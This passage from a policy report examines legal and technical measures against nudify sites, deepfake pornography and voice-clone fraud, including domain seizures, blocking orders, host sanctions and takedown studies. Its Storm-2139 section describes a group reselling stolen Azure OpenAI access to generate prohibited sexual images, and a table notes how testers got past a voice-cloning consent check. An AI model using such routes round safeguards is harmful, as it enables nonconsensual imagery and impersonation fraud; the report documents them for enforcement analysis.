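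Investigators shared the evidence between countries under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* lists the provisions they used. One lets a country ask another to preserve computer data before anyone can delete it. Others cover ordering companies to hand over data and seizing data. Preservation is important because a seizure notice warns the operator that police are interested, and an operator who still controls the server can erase it.

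The arrest probably did more than the seizure to keep CFAKE offline, because an operator who was still at large could have bought another domain name that afternoon. But the arrest depended on the suspect being in France, which belongs to the treaty and had police willing to investigate. If the suspect had been in a less cooperative country, the Americans could still have seized the two domain names, but they probably could have done little else.

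The case is also a limited precedent for action against nudify services, because CFAKE and SOCFAKE showed finished images to the public. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish a sexually explicit digital forgery of an identifiable adult without that person's consent, if the image is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm. A nudify site that sends an image only to the customer who ordered it arguably has not published it. The customer may commit the crime later by posting the image, or may never post it.

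Prosecutors could argue that the operator aids customers who publish the images, as San Francisco's lawyers argue under other laws. They would probably have to show that the operator meant to help customers publish the images, not just make them. A nudify site with a public gallery of customers' results would be an easier target. A site that makes sexual images of children would also be easier to target, because federal child pornography law covers producing and possessing such images as well as publishing them. Seizing a site that privately generates images of adults would have a firm legal basis only if Congress made running the tool a crime.

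### Twelve sites in Manhattan

Three months later, prosecutors in New York used a state law to make a larger seizure. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office reports in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that a court order allowed it to take 12 domain names from sites that published and sold deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life. The office announced the seizure on September 14 and called it the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites.

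The Manhattan district attorney's seizure of 12 deepfake porn sites began with one woman's complaint that a site was showing images of her. *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (Lane, 2026) reports that the seizures relied on New York's law against unlawfully disseminating or publishing an intimate image, a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in jail. A local prosecutor could therefore take the sites offline without a serious charge or a named defendant, which makes seizure much easier than a lawsuit like San Francisco's.

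But prosecutors had not charged anyone when they announced the seizures, and the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many similar sites were still running. Whoever ran the 12 sites may still have the videos and the customer list. Bragg's office promised to monitor the sites to keep them from returning under other names. If it makes no arrests, it will probably have to do this for a long time.

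Accounts differ on what the 12 sites did. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, writes that users could create pornography on them. According to the district attorney's announcement, people under investigation made the videos with AI tools and then sold them through the sites. The announcement is first-hand and fits the law the prosecutors used, which covers dissemination and publication. The Manhattan seizures, like the CFAKE case, are therefore not clear authority for seizing the domain of a site that only generates images.

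### Where nudify operators buy their names

Registrars don't need a criminal statute to drop a customer, so they can act against a nudify site that a prosecutor might struggle to reach. ISD looked up the registrars of the 181 sites it studied. Namecheap had sold 65 of the names, about 36 percent. GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar service had each sold about 12 percent, and Hostinger 3 percent. Namecheap, GoDaddy and Cloudflare are American companies, so American courts can reach the registrars of about 60 percent of the sites.

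Some registrars already help, as they did in San Francisco's lawsuit, where some may have acted before the city had won any injunction.

A registrar that suspends one name at a time will achieve little, because operators own spares. Nine of the 181 domains, for instance, share a server address and an icon. Outsiders have to infer common ownership from such traces, but the registrar knows which account bought each name and how the customer paid. It could suspend every nudify domain in the account at once and look for unused names that resemble them. An operator could still spread purchases over several accounts and registrars, but would have to do so before losing the first name.

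### What happened after police seized booter sites

Nobody seems to have measured whether seizing domains reduces the number of fake nudes. The best evidence comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Like nudify sites, they sell a harmful service for a few dollars to people with little technical skill, many of them teenagers, and their operators can change domain names quickly. Booter attacks are easier to count than fake nudes because researchers run honeypots, decoy machines that look like the badly configured servers booters exploit. Honeypots record attacks regardless of which website sold them.

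In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced the arrest of three operators. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used honeypot records to show that attacks then fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. The researchers modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and for seasonal changes such as the rise during school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction. The attack counts that booters publish on their own sites dropped at the same times.

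*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger campaign, in which the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters in December 2022, about half of those then operating, and 13 more domains in May 2023. The researchers combined data from two honeypot networks with records from a network security company and weekly totals from 207 booters. They also hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could count the people who still tried to visit.

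| | December 2018 | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains seized | 15 | 49 | 13 |
| Change in attacks | Down about a third | Down 20–40% | No clear effect |
| How long it lasted | At least 10 weeks | At most about 6 weeks | Not applicable |
| Booters that returned | At least one | 25 of 48 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time to return | Not measured | 19 hours | 42 hours |

The seizures alone may have achieved less than these figures suggest. Both December operations included arrests, and in 2022 Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Attacks also often fall around Christmas. Vu and colleagues therefore treat the 2022 drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect.

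The booters that returned did so quickly, but their new domains drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the seized ones had. Most had kept almost the same name and changed only the domain ending, and many announced the new address on Telegram, but most customers did not follow. A nudify service with a Telegram channel would therefore probably lose most of its traffic after a seizure, although services with many loyal subscribers may do better than booters did.

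Attacks nevertheless recovered, mostly because new small booters opened. Two large booters that together reported over half of all attacks had survived both rounds of seizures. So seizures badly damaged the businesses that lost their domains but only briefly affected the booter market as a whole. The same would probably happen with nudify sites, which are easy to start because anyone can download the image model.

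In May 2023, police mostly returned to earlier targets, as nine of the 11 booters had already lost a domain in December. Those nine had needed persistence to survive, and they had learned to prepare. The median time between registering a new name and reopening was one hour. Some operators had also moved their domains to foreign registrars. American registrars had sold 88 percent of the domains seized in December but 69 percent of those seized in May, and Namecheap's share fell from 82 to 54 percent. The 13 domains seized in May are too few to establish a trend, but Namecheap should expect this kind of displacement if it becomes stricter with nudify sites.

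Repeated seizures may still be worthwhile because 23 of the 48 booters never came back. In Telegram messages, one operator called the income "risky and unsustainable", and another offered to sell the booter's source code. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the study, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of easy tools for teenagers. This argument is at least as strong for nudify sites because so many known cases involve schoolchildren.

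Police could also target sites that supply others. Collier and colleagues think that closing Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018 disrupted several smaller ones that had bought their attacks from it. Some nudify operators similarly sell other sites access to their models. Seizing the domain where such a supplier receives requests could stop its resellers' sites too, at least until the supplier gives them a new address.

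The longest effect that Collier and colleagues measured came from a forum's ban rather than a seizure. In October 2016, Hack Forums, a popular hacking forum, closed its section for booters and banned their advertisements, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. Britain's National Crime Agency later spent only a few thousand pounds on Google ads that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. While the ads ran, from December 2017 to June 2018, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks in the United States continued to grow. A police notice on a seized nudify site could give a similar warning to people who had just tried to use the site.

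### Britain's blocking powers

A country that controls neither the registry nor the registrar can still tell its own internet providers to block a site. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order, which it calls business disruption measures. A service restriction order, under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, applies to companies that provide supporting services, such as advertising. An access restriction order, under section 146, requires internet providers and others to block the service. Ofcom can apply for one if a service restriction order has not prevented significant harm or probably would not.

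Ofcom does not appear to have obtained either kind of order by early December 2026. It came closest with an online suicide forum that reports have linked to over 130 deaths in Britain. In May 2026, Ofcom fined the forum £950,000 and found that British visitors could still reach it despite its geoblock. According to MLex (2026), Ofcom was preparing to apply for a blocking order if the forum did not comply within ten working days. The forum then improved its geoblock. In July, Ofcom announced that "all possible legal routes under the Act have now been exhausted".

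Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explains in a letter to a House of Lords committee that Ofcom can only start the court process while a site is breaking its duties. A site that geoblocks British visitors is no longer in breach, even if its operator could readmit them the next day. Itai Tech blocked British visitors soon after Ofcom began investigating it. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, so did several of the 25 high-risk services that Ofcom contacted in a programme on intimate images.

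For ordinary visitors, a working geoblock and a court-ordered block have nearly the same result, so the threat of an order has some value even if Ofcom never gets one. But an operator can quietly lift its own geoblock, so Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom apply in advance for an order against a site that has withdrawn but could easily return. Such an order would not punish the operator much, since it has already given up its British visitors, but it would keep the site blocked if the operator lifted its geoblock.

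Griffiths also asks for "dynamic" orders that Ofcom could extend to copies of a blocked site without returning to court. This would probably help most against nudify sites. Half of the seized booters that returned in December 2022 did so in under a day, and a court that considers each new name separately would be too slow to keep up. Another proposal would let Ofcom use disruption measures when a provider does not pay a fine. Ofcom has issued 31 online safety fines worth over £7 million against 11 providers, but only two have paid, and their £135,000 is less than 2 percent of the total.

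On April 1, 2026, ISD could open 163 of the 181 nudify sites in its sample from a British connection, and only two of those 163 checked users' ages properly. But British visitors made just 3.1 million of the 161 million visits to the ten largest sites over three months, so even a perfect block in Britain would reduce their visits by only about 2 percent. It could protect many British teenagers from the temptation of sites that are easy to open without putting any large operator out of business.

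A block would also miss people who use a VPN. Vu and colleagues found that visitors to seized booter sites used detectable VPNs or other proxies in only about 2 percent of sessions, although they were trying to buy something illegal. Those visitors had no national block to evade, so the figure does not show how many would use a VPN if they needed one. It does suggest that many customers of such services habitually take few precautions.

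### When a block hits the wrong sites

In April 2013, Australians could not open more than 1,200 websites because the country's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, had asked internet providers to block a single site that it suspected of investment fraud. The regulator gave the providers the site's numerical address, which the other sites shared. Its staff did not know that many websites can share one address. One of the blocked sites belonged to Melbourne Free University, which organises free public lectures. The regulator later disclosed that another of its requests had affected about 250,000 sites, though nearly all of them had no substantial content.

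It would be easy to make the same mistake with nudify sites. Many of them use Cloudflare, whose customers often share IP addresses, so blocking one address could also cut off shops, charities and newspapers. Internet providers can avoid most of this by blocking the domain name instead. They would still need to check that innocent users don't share the name, as they do when a web host gives each customer a subdomain.

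An Australian parliamentary committee investigated the blocks and recommended in 2015 that agencies have staff with enough technical knowledge, or borrow them from another agency, and that a senior official approve each request to block a site. It also recommended that visitors to a blocked site see a page that names the agency, gives a general reason and explains how to seek a review. These measures cost little, and the page is particularly useful because the owner of a wrongly blocked site may otherwise assume that the server has failed.

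Blocks should also have an end date, because domain names change hands. Registrations for the booter domains the FBI had seized lapsed in early August 2023, less than eight months after the first seizures. If a nudify site's name lapses, an honest buyer could acquire a name that a whole country still blocks. Police should keep renewing the names they seize, because the old operator might buy back a name that lapses.

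## Hosting companies, content delivery networks and cloud accounts

Suspending or blocking a domain name leaves the server behind it running. The companies that supply the server could do an operator more harm by shutting it down, since the site can't load at any address without a server. But operators usually buy different parts of their hosting from different companies, and some parts are much easier to replace than others.

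### The parts behind the website

When somebody opens a nudify site, their browser usually connects first to a content delivery network (CDN), which hides the operator's server and absorbs denial-of-service attacks. A web host behind the CDN stores the pages, customer accounts and unspent credits.

An uploaded photo then goes to a machine with a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs image models. The operator may rent this machine by the hour from another company. Some operators don't run a model themselves and instead send the photo to an AI company or another nudify service, where they need an account. The Tokyo developer's app, for example, relied on Grok.

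| Part | What the operator loses if the supplier withdraws | How the operator can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| CDN | Speed, protection from attacks, a hidden server address | Join another CDN and change the domain's settings |
| Web host | The website, and any customer records without a backup | Copy the site to another host |
| Rented graphics processors | The ability to make images | Rent others and download the model again |
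| Account with an AI company | The ability to make images, and access to the model | Find another company that will make them, or run an open-weight model |

Outsiders can see a site's content delivery network more easily than its other providers. ISD found Cloudflare in front of 104 of its 181 sites (58 percent) and Vercel, which hosts and delivers websites, in front of another 28 (16 percent). About three-quarters of the sites therefore depend on one of two American companies. Indicator also found Cloudflare on five of ten leading sites in late 2025.

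ISD thinks a few companies, such as Cloudflare, Namecheap and Google, could disrupt much of the trade in the short term, but it also warns that operators can move quickly to other suppliers. If Cloudflare dropped all 104 sites tomorrow, many would be slow or unreachable that day, but most could probably be working normally through another CDN within the week. Lasting disruption would probably require several suppliers to act together, as ISD notes.

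Google is less important to these sites than its presence on them suggests. It issued the security certificates for 58 percent of them, which let a browser encrypt the connection and check that it has reached the right site. Google's share matches Cloudflare's, probably because Cloudflare automatically obtains certificates for its customers and often gets them from Google. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that also issues certificates free and automatically, supplied another 31 percent. Google's Tag Manager, which helps site owners measure visits and ads, is on 93 sites, but a site can run well without it.

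Outsiders know least about the graphics processors. ISD surveyed domain records, certificates and web pages, none of which show where the model runs. The company that rents out the processor can see that a customer is using it but may not know what for.

Even if investigators could identify these companies, cutting off nudify services' access to processors would be difficult because nudification needs little computing power. Stable Diffusion runs on a good gaming computer. If a picture takes ten seconds on a processor that rents for $1 an hour, the computing costs about 0.3 cents. Customers typically pay 10 to 50 cents a picture, so an operator could pay a less scrupulous supplier five times that hourly rate and still profit on every sale.

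### How Cloudflare and Amazon handle complaints

Cloudflare distinguishes between hosting a website and protecting one. Under a policy it published in August 2022, it may remove material it hosts, but it rarely withdraws its security and delivery services because of what a customer publishes. It compares those services to a fire brigade, which protects a house regardless of who lives there. When someone complains about a site that Cloudflare only protects, it generally forwards the complaint to the site's host and operator.

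Cloudflare has a point, because dropping a customer doesn't delete the site, which stays on the operator's server and only becomes easier to attack. But victims can't complain directly to a host whose identity Cloudflare hides, and forwarding their complaints to the operator is pointless when the operator's whole business is making fake nudes.

Amazon can do more when it is the actual host, because it can switch off the server. In July 2025, Wired reported on the audit in which Lakatos had linked Amazon and Cloudflare to 62 of 85 nudify sites. Amazon told Wired that its terms require customers to obey applicable laws and that it acts quickly on reports of violations. Cloudflare did not respond to Wired's questions. Eight months later, ISD still found Cloudflare in front of more than half the sites on its own, longer list, so publicity had not persuaded Cloudflare to stop serving nudify sites.

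Amazon's approach has the same weakness as Mastercard's, because both companies mostly wait for a report before acting. Victims rarely know who hosts a site, so a regulator's list of confirmed nudify services would help hosts as well as card networks.

Cloudflare has occasionally dropped a customer over content. In September 2022 it stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment campaigns, and several other companies also withdrew. Cambridge researchers Vu, Hutchings and Anderson found that the forum had outages for several weeks, then recovered once the campaigners lost interest. A nudify operator might give up sooner, since few customers will wait weeks for a site when others are open. But Kiwi Farms had enemies eager to attack it as soon as it lost its protection, which a little-known nudify site may not have.

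Cloudflare's records could be more useful to investigators than its refusal of service. Cloudflare knows the address of the server it hides, and its account records may show who pays for the account and which other sites the customer has. A prosecutor with a court order could use this information to approach the real host.

Bellingcat found some of the domains of Clothoff and related brands on dedicated servers, which a host can switch off without affecting other customers. If a site shares a server with others, the host has to remove that site individually to avoid affecting the others.

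### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which closed in early May 2025, is the best-known site in this field to close after losing a supplier. Its operators said they would not relaunch it and that the domain would eventually expire, according to NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025).

404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish why the site closed or which service it had lost. The provider may have been a web host, a storage company or another kind of supplier, so the closure is weak evidence about any one of them.

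The operators may also have had other reasons to stop. The US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, on April 28, and President Trump had already indicated he would sign it. Journalists at CBC and Bellingcat were investigating who ran the site, and in May they linked a Canadian pharmacist to it. An operator who expects a new criminal law and public exposure might close even if another host is available, and would have good reason to blame a supplier.

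Whatever its cause, the closure of MrDeepFakes helped the people whose images were on the site. Anyone could find and watch its tens of thousands of posts, and the closure stopped users from adding more there. It would have helped much less if those users posted the same amount elsewhere.

### Did the users move elsewhere?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for these users on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, and the researchers call the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes and deepfakes, whose rules allow only depictions of adults with some public profile. Website B is an older image site where users label their own posts with tags such as "AI-generated",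 "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

A simple count before and after the closure would be misleading, because pornography sites grow and shrink for many reasons. The researchers therefore estimated how many posts each deepfake category would have received if nothing had happened. They used a method called synthetic control, which works as follows:

1. Take the other pornographic categories on the same site, which the closure and the new law should not have affected much.
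2. Give each of them a weight between zero and one, with all the weights adding up to one, so that the weighted average follows the deepfake category as closely as possible before the end of April.
3. Continue the same weighted average after April, and treat it as the expected level.
4. Subtract the expected level from the real number of posts each week.

To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the exercise for each of the other categories as if it had been the affected one. For each category, they divided the average squared gap after April by the average squared gap before it, then ranked the results. The probability that the deepfake category would rank first among the 27 by luck is 1 in 27, or about 0.037.

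| Site and category | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
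| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven measures rose clearly above the expected level and stayed there. The other two differed from it by no more than chance could explain, although posts tagged "Celebrities" fell. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law moved activity between sites without reducing it overall.

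The increases vary widely in size. Over the 23 weeks after the House vote, Website A's gap totals about 17,000 posts, compared with some 75,000 in that section over the whole study. The gap on 4chan is about 76,000 of nearly 500,000 posts. On Website B it is only about 2,400 of 44,000, which is statistically clear but would hardly matter to victims.

### Why displacement may not explain the increase

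MrDeepFakes was probably too small to account for these increases. An earlier study that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite counted 48,734 posts there by 1,880 contributors, or roughly 130 posts a week over the site's seven years. Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepFakes was presumably busier at the end than at the beginning, and people who had only watched videos there may have started posting elsewhere, but most of the extra posts probably had another source.

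The timing on Website A supports the same conclusion. Its deepfake section began to rise above the expected level in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. The researchers suggest that users anticipated the American law or were reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on March 16. When they reran the analysis from that date, the average gap was slightly larger, at 763 posts a week. This shows that the increase doesn't depend on the exact date chosen, but it also makes the closure a less likely cause.

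Better AI tools are a simpler explanation, which the researchers do not discuss among their study's limitations. The Chinese company Alibaba released Wan 2.1, an open-weight video model, in late February 2025, a few weeks before Website A's deepfake section began growing rapidly. Better models make deepfakes easier to produce but do not help produce most of the content in the comparison categories, which is largely ordinary photos and videos. The weighted average would then underestimate how fast deepfake posts would have grown anyway, and the method would count growth from better tools as displacement.

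The figures for 4chan have a different problem, because the site was down from April 14 to April 25 and came back just three days before the House vote. Its boards may have recovered at different speeds for reasons unrelated to either event. With only ten boards to rank, even a first-place result would occur by chance one time in ten. The content also differs from that of MrDeepFakes, which mostly showed celebrities. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classified 86 percent as requests for synthetic sexual images, most of them of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

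Website B's tags are an imperfect measure too. An "AI-generated" picture may show a person who doesn't exist, and users worried about the new law could have stopped using the "Celebrities" tag without changing what they posted.

Even a perfect comparison could not separate the effects of the House vote and the closure, because they happened only a week apart. The law might have frightened some people into stopping while the closure sent others to Website A, and the study would measure only the net effect.

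The study is therefore good evidence that deepfake posting on three large sites did not fall after MrDeepFakes closed, but poor evidence that the closure caused it to rise. It also does not count views, or the posts that MrDeepFakes would have received had it stayed open. The closure may have prevented some harm even while the wider trade kept growing.

If users did move, some went to Website A, which is harder to regulate. As far as the researchers could tell, it ignores removal requests. It also uses several domains and registrars and has infrastructure linked to Belize. Website B, which generally removes material on request and says it will follow Britain's age-check rules, gained far fewer posts. The researchers point to a similar result in 2018, when two large American sites for sex advertisements closed around the time of a new federal law. Within months, offshore sites gained advertisements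 and visitors.

### Sanctions on bulletproof hosts

An operator whom ordinary hosts refuse can turn to bulletproof hosting, whose providers promise to ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Nudify operators don't appear to need it at present, since so many use Cloudflare and Amazon. They would have more reason to pay for it if those two companies became stricter, so it matters whether governments can close bulletproof hosts.

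In 2025 the United States and its allies imposed financial sanctions on some hosting companies. An American sanctions listing freezes a host's property in the United States and forbids Americans to do business with the company. Many foreign banks and suppliers also stay away because they fear losing access to the American market. This can make it harder for the host to collect payments, rent space in data centres and connect to other networks, but the listing itself doesn't switch off any servers.

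In February 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Zservers, a Russian hosting company, for supporting ransomware groups such as LockBit, which lock victims' files and demand payment to release them (The Hacker News, 2025). Dutch police took 127 of the company's servers in Amsterdam offline the same week. Sanctions alone could not have taken the servers offline, and the police could do so only because Zservers had put them in the Netherlands.

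Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, is the clearest case of a host that kept operating despite enforcement. The Insider reports that a Moscow court ordered the detention of its chief executive and two employees in April 2025, in a case involving alleged drug trafficking. The US Treasury sanctioned four Aeza companies and four people in July. By November, officials were accusing Aeza of changing its name and moving its infrastructure through front companies to avoid the sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*.

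One of those front companies, Hypercore, was in the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Britain and the United States sanctioned Hypercore on November 19. Britain also sanctioned Aeza that day, more than four months after the United States had. The European Union still had not sanctioned Aeza when the Czech news site Investigace.cz asked the European Commission about its plans and received no comment, according to the investigative news site VSquare. Aeza could therefore continue to do business in the EU. This gap may be particularly useful to a host because the organisation that allocates internet addresses across Europe and Russia is in Amsterdam and must follow EU sanctions.

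The November measures mainly targeted another Russian host, Media Land, which officials accuse of serving the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. The United States, Britain and Australia acted together this time. According to The Record, the people they listed include Media Land's director, its financial manager and a man who allegedly collected customers' payments. Naming the person who handles the money makes some sense, because a host can change its company name much faster than it can find a replacement its criminal customers trust.

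In the British National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), a senior officer at the agency predicted that the measures would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan and carry out attacks. The agency did not say how to measure this. One useful measure, which security researchers can observe from outside, would be how many of a host's servers still respond each week after it is sanctioned. Without such figures, Aeza's behaviour is the best guide. It suggests that sanctions make a bulletproof host more expensive to run but do not close it.

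Even that could have some value against nudify sites. A ransomware group that expects to earn millions from one victim will pay extra for hosting. A nudify site that sells images for 50 cents has less money to spare, though its costs are so low that a higher hosting bill alone probably wouldn't put it out of business. Addresses belonging to a bulletproof host also have a bad reputation, so security software may block the site for some visitors.

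### Renting from the big clouds through a middleman

An offshore business can use respectable hosts without dealing with them directly by going through a reseller such as Funnull. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company based in the Philippines, and its administrator in May 2025. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals, who used them for fake investment websites. Americans had reported losing more than $200 million to scams connected with Funnull.

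The arrangement made scammers' sites harder to block, because many businesses depend on Amazon and Microsoft addresses and a network operator can't block them all. The security company Silent Push had traced more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Both companies could close the accounts, but Funnull could rent more addresses under other names.

Sanctions should hurt Funnull more than Aeza, because Funnull's suppliers include American companies that must obey them. But a cloud company can refuse a sanctioned customer only if it recognises the customer. If Funnull rents through a third party whose account looks ordinary, Amazon may break the sanctions without knowing it. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to help cloud companies identify such customers. There is little public evidence on how much business Funnull lost, so we can't yet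 tell whether the sanctions worked.

Seizing the middleman's own systems is a more direct remedy. In January 2026, Microsoft and police in several countries took down RedVDS, which rented out cheap, disposable Windows desktops that customers controlled over the internet. Fraudsters used them with AI tools that helped them choose targets and impersonate people. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* attributes about $70 million in reported American fraud losses to activity on RedVDS since March 2025. The operation removed RedVDS's marketplaces and customer portals as well as its infrastructure, so customers could no longer order replacements there.

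### Storm-2139 and stolen access to an AI service

The services discussed so far mostly run models that nobody can withdraw. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, however, depended on commercial AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Its members used stolen customer credentials and resold the access to people who wanted images that the services prohibit. Some of these were nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

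The group divided its work much as the nudify trade does. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes "creators" who developed the tools, "providers" who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who made the images. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that one of the services had more than 3,500 users. The tipster may have been a rival or a disgruntled member, so the number is uncertain.

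Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on December 19, 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the suit as a trademark case. The judge let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the defendants' business, and the court made the filings public in January 2025. Like the software maker in the spam studies, Microsoft was an injured company with its own evidence, good lawyers and a commercial reason to continue, an advantage that the victims of nudify sites lack.

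The seizure also produced information. Members discussed the lawsuit in channels that Microsoft was monitoring, guessed at one another's identities and sent its lawyers emails blaming other members. Some also published the lawyers' personal details and photographs. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants:

- Arian Yadegarnia, of Iran
- Alan Krysiak, of the United Kingdom
- Ricky Yuen, of Hong Kong
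- Phát Phùng Tấn, of Vietnam

These are Microsoft's allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Microsoft had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign police.

The four named defendants would be as difficult to pursue as San Francisco's. A Virginia court can do little to someone in Iran, though cooperative police could reach the defendant in Britain and the two people in the United States. Microsoft mentions no arrest or judgment in its later summary of the case. It reports such results for other cases on the same page, including prison sentences in Egypt for members of a group that sold phishing kits, so it would probably have mentioned any in this case.

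Dark Reading's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Malicious Copilot AI Use* reports that Microsoft revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. Microsoft could cut off access to its own service without the court, and this worked regardless of where the members lived, which host they used or how their customers paid. A business that resells another company's model depends on that company for every image, so the company can stop the whole business if it can tell the reseller's requests from those of honest customers. Stolen credentials make this difficult, because the requests appear to come from the customer who owns the account.

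Microsoft says the operation cut off Storm-2139's revenue, but gives no figures for the group's customers or sales before and after. It did give a figure for an earlier case, estimating that its action against sellers of fraudulent Microsoft accounts had reduced fake sign-ups by about 60 percent. A comparable figure for Storm-2139 would still not account for customers who switched to other tools. Those who only wanted fake nudes of celebrities, for example, could use an open-weight model.

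## Voice-clone scams, telephone carriers and criminal marketplaces

Most voice-cloning tools are lawful products. Many of the companies that sell them have American offices, so American officials could take them to court without help from abroad. Yet no regulator appears to have taken enforcement action against a voice-cloning service in 2025 or 2026 for letting fraudsters imitate people. Officials have mostly acted against the phone calls, the sellers of tools made for fraud, and the marketplaces where scammers buy services and launder money.

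### A tick box for consent

A voice-cloning company could make fraud harder by checking that the speaker agreed to the cloning. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined six companies' products. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies do not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami describes the checks the testers found.

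| Company | Consent check | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user ticks a box stating that the speaker agreed | Anyone can tick the box |
| Resemble AI | The user records the voice live instead of uploading a file | Testers got past it by playing a recording from a computer |
| Descript | The speaker reads out a specific consent statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

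Only Descript's check would do much to stop a fraudster who has a recording from social media, and the fraudster could get around it by cloning the voice with a competitor's product and having the clone read the statement. If all six companies adopted the check, a skilled fraudster could still run an open-weight voice model at home, but the check would block people who only know how to use a website. It would also block some patients who have lost their voices and want to recreate them from old recordings, unless the companies found another way to verify them.

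The test measured safeguards, and nobody seems to know how often fraudsters use these products. Victims usually can't tell which software made the voice on the phone, or whether software made it at all.

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026), working with law students at UCLA, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. The complaint, which does not oblige anyone to act, alleges that users can make a convincing voice clone from seconds of audio and that Speechify still relies on little more than a tick box as a safeguard. The group cites FTC figures showing that consumers reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That total covers every kind of impersonation, including many scams that did not use a cloned voice.

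The FTC could try to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The people fraudsters imitate or deceive never signed up for the product, so they could hardly have avoided the harm. A company could answer that its lawful customers benefit a great deal, and that the FTC can't show which losses came from its software.

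A 2024 FTC rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies lets the commission seek refunds and civil penalties. GALA's *FTC’s Ever-Expanding Remedies Toolkit* describes how the FTC used the rule in July 2025 against a debt-relief business whose staff allegedly posed as customers' banks and the Social Security Administration. The rule would cover a scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank, but not one who uses it to pose as the victim's grandson.

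TechYes reported that the FTC proposed in 2024 to close this gap by covering the impersonation of individuals, including with voice clones. The proposal also covered companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know, or have reason to know, how customers will use them. That would have been the most direct way to take action against a voice-cloning company. But the complaint against Speechify relies on Section 5 and state laws, which suggests that the FTC had not adopted the proposal two years later.

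The FTC has acted against at least one company in a related business, Air AI, which sold software for automated phone calls. The FTC said Air AI had misled small businesses about their likely earnings and their right to a refund, and a March 2026 settlement banned the company from marketing business opportunities. The case did not involve voice imitation. It is much easier to prove that a company made false promises to its customers than that it is responsible for what they do with its product.

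### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the calls and paid a magician to make the recording with ElevenLabs' software. The calls displayed the phone number of a former leader of the state's Democratic Party.

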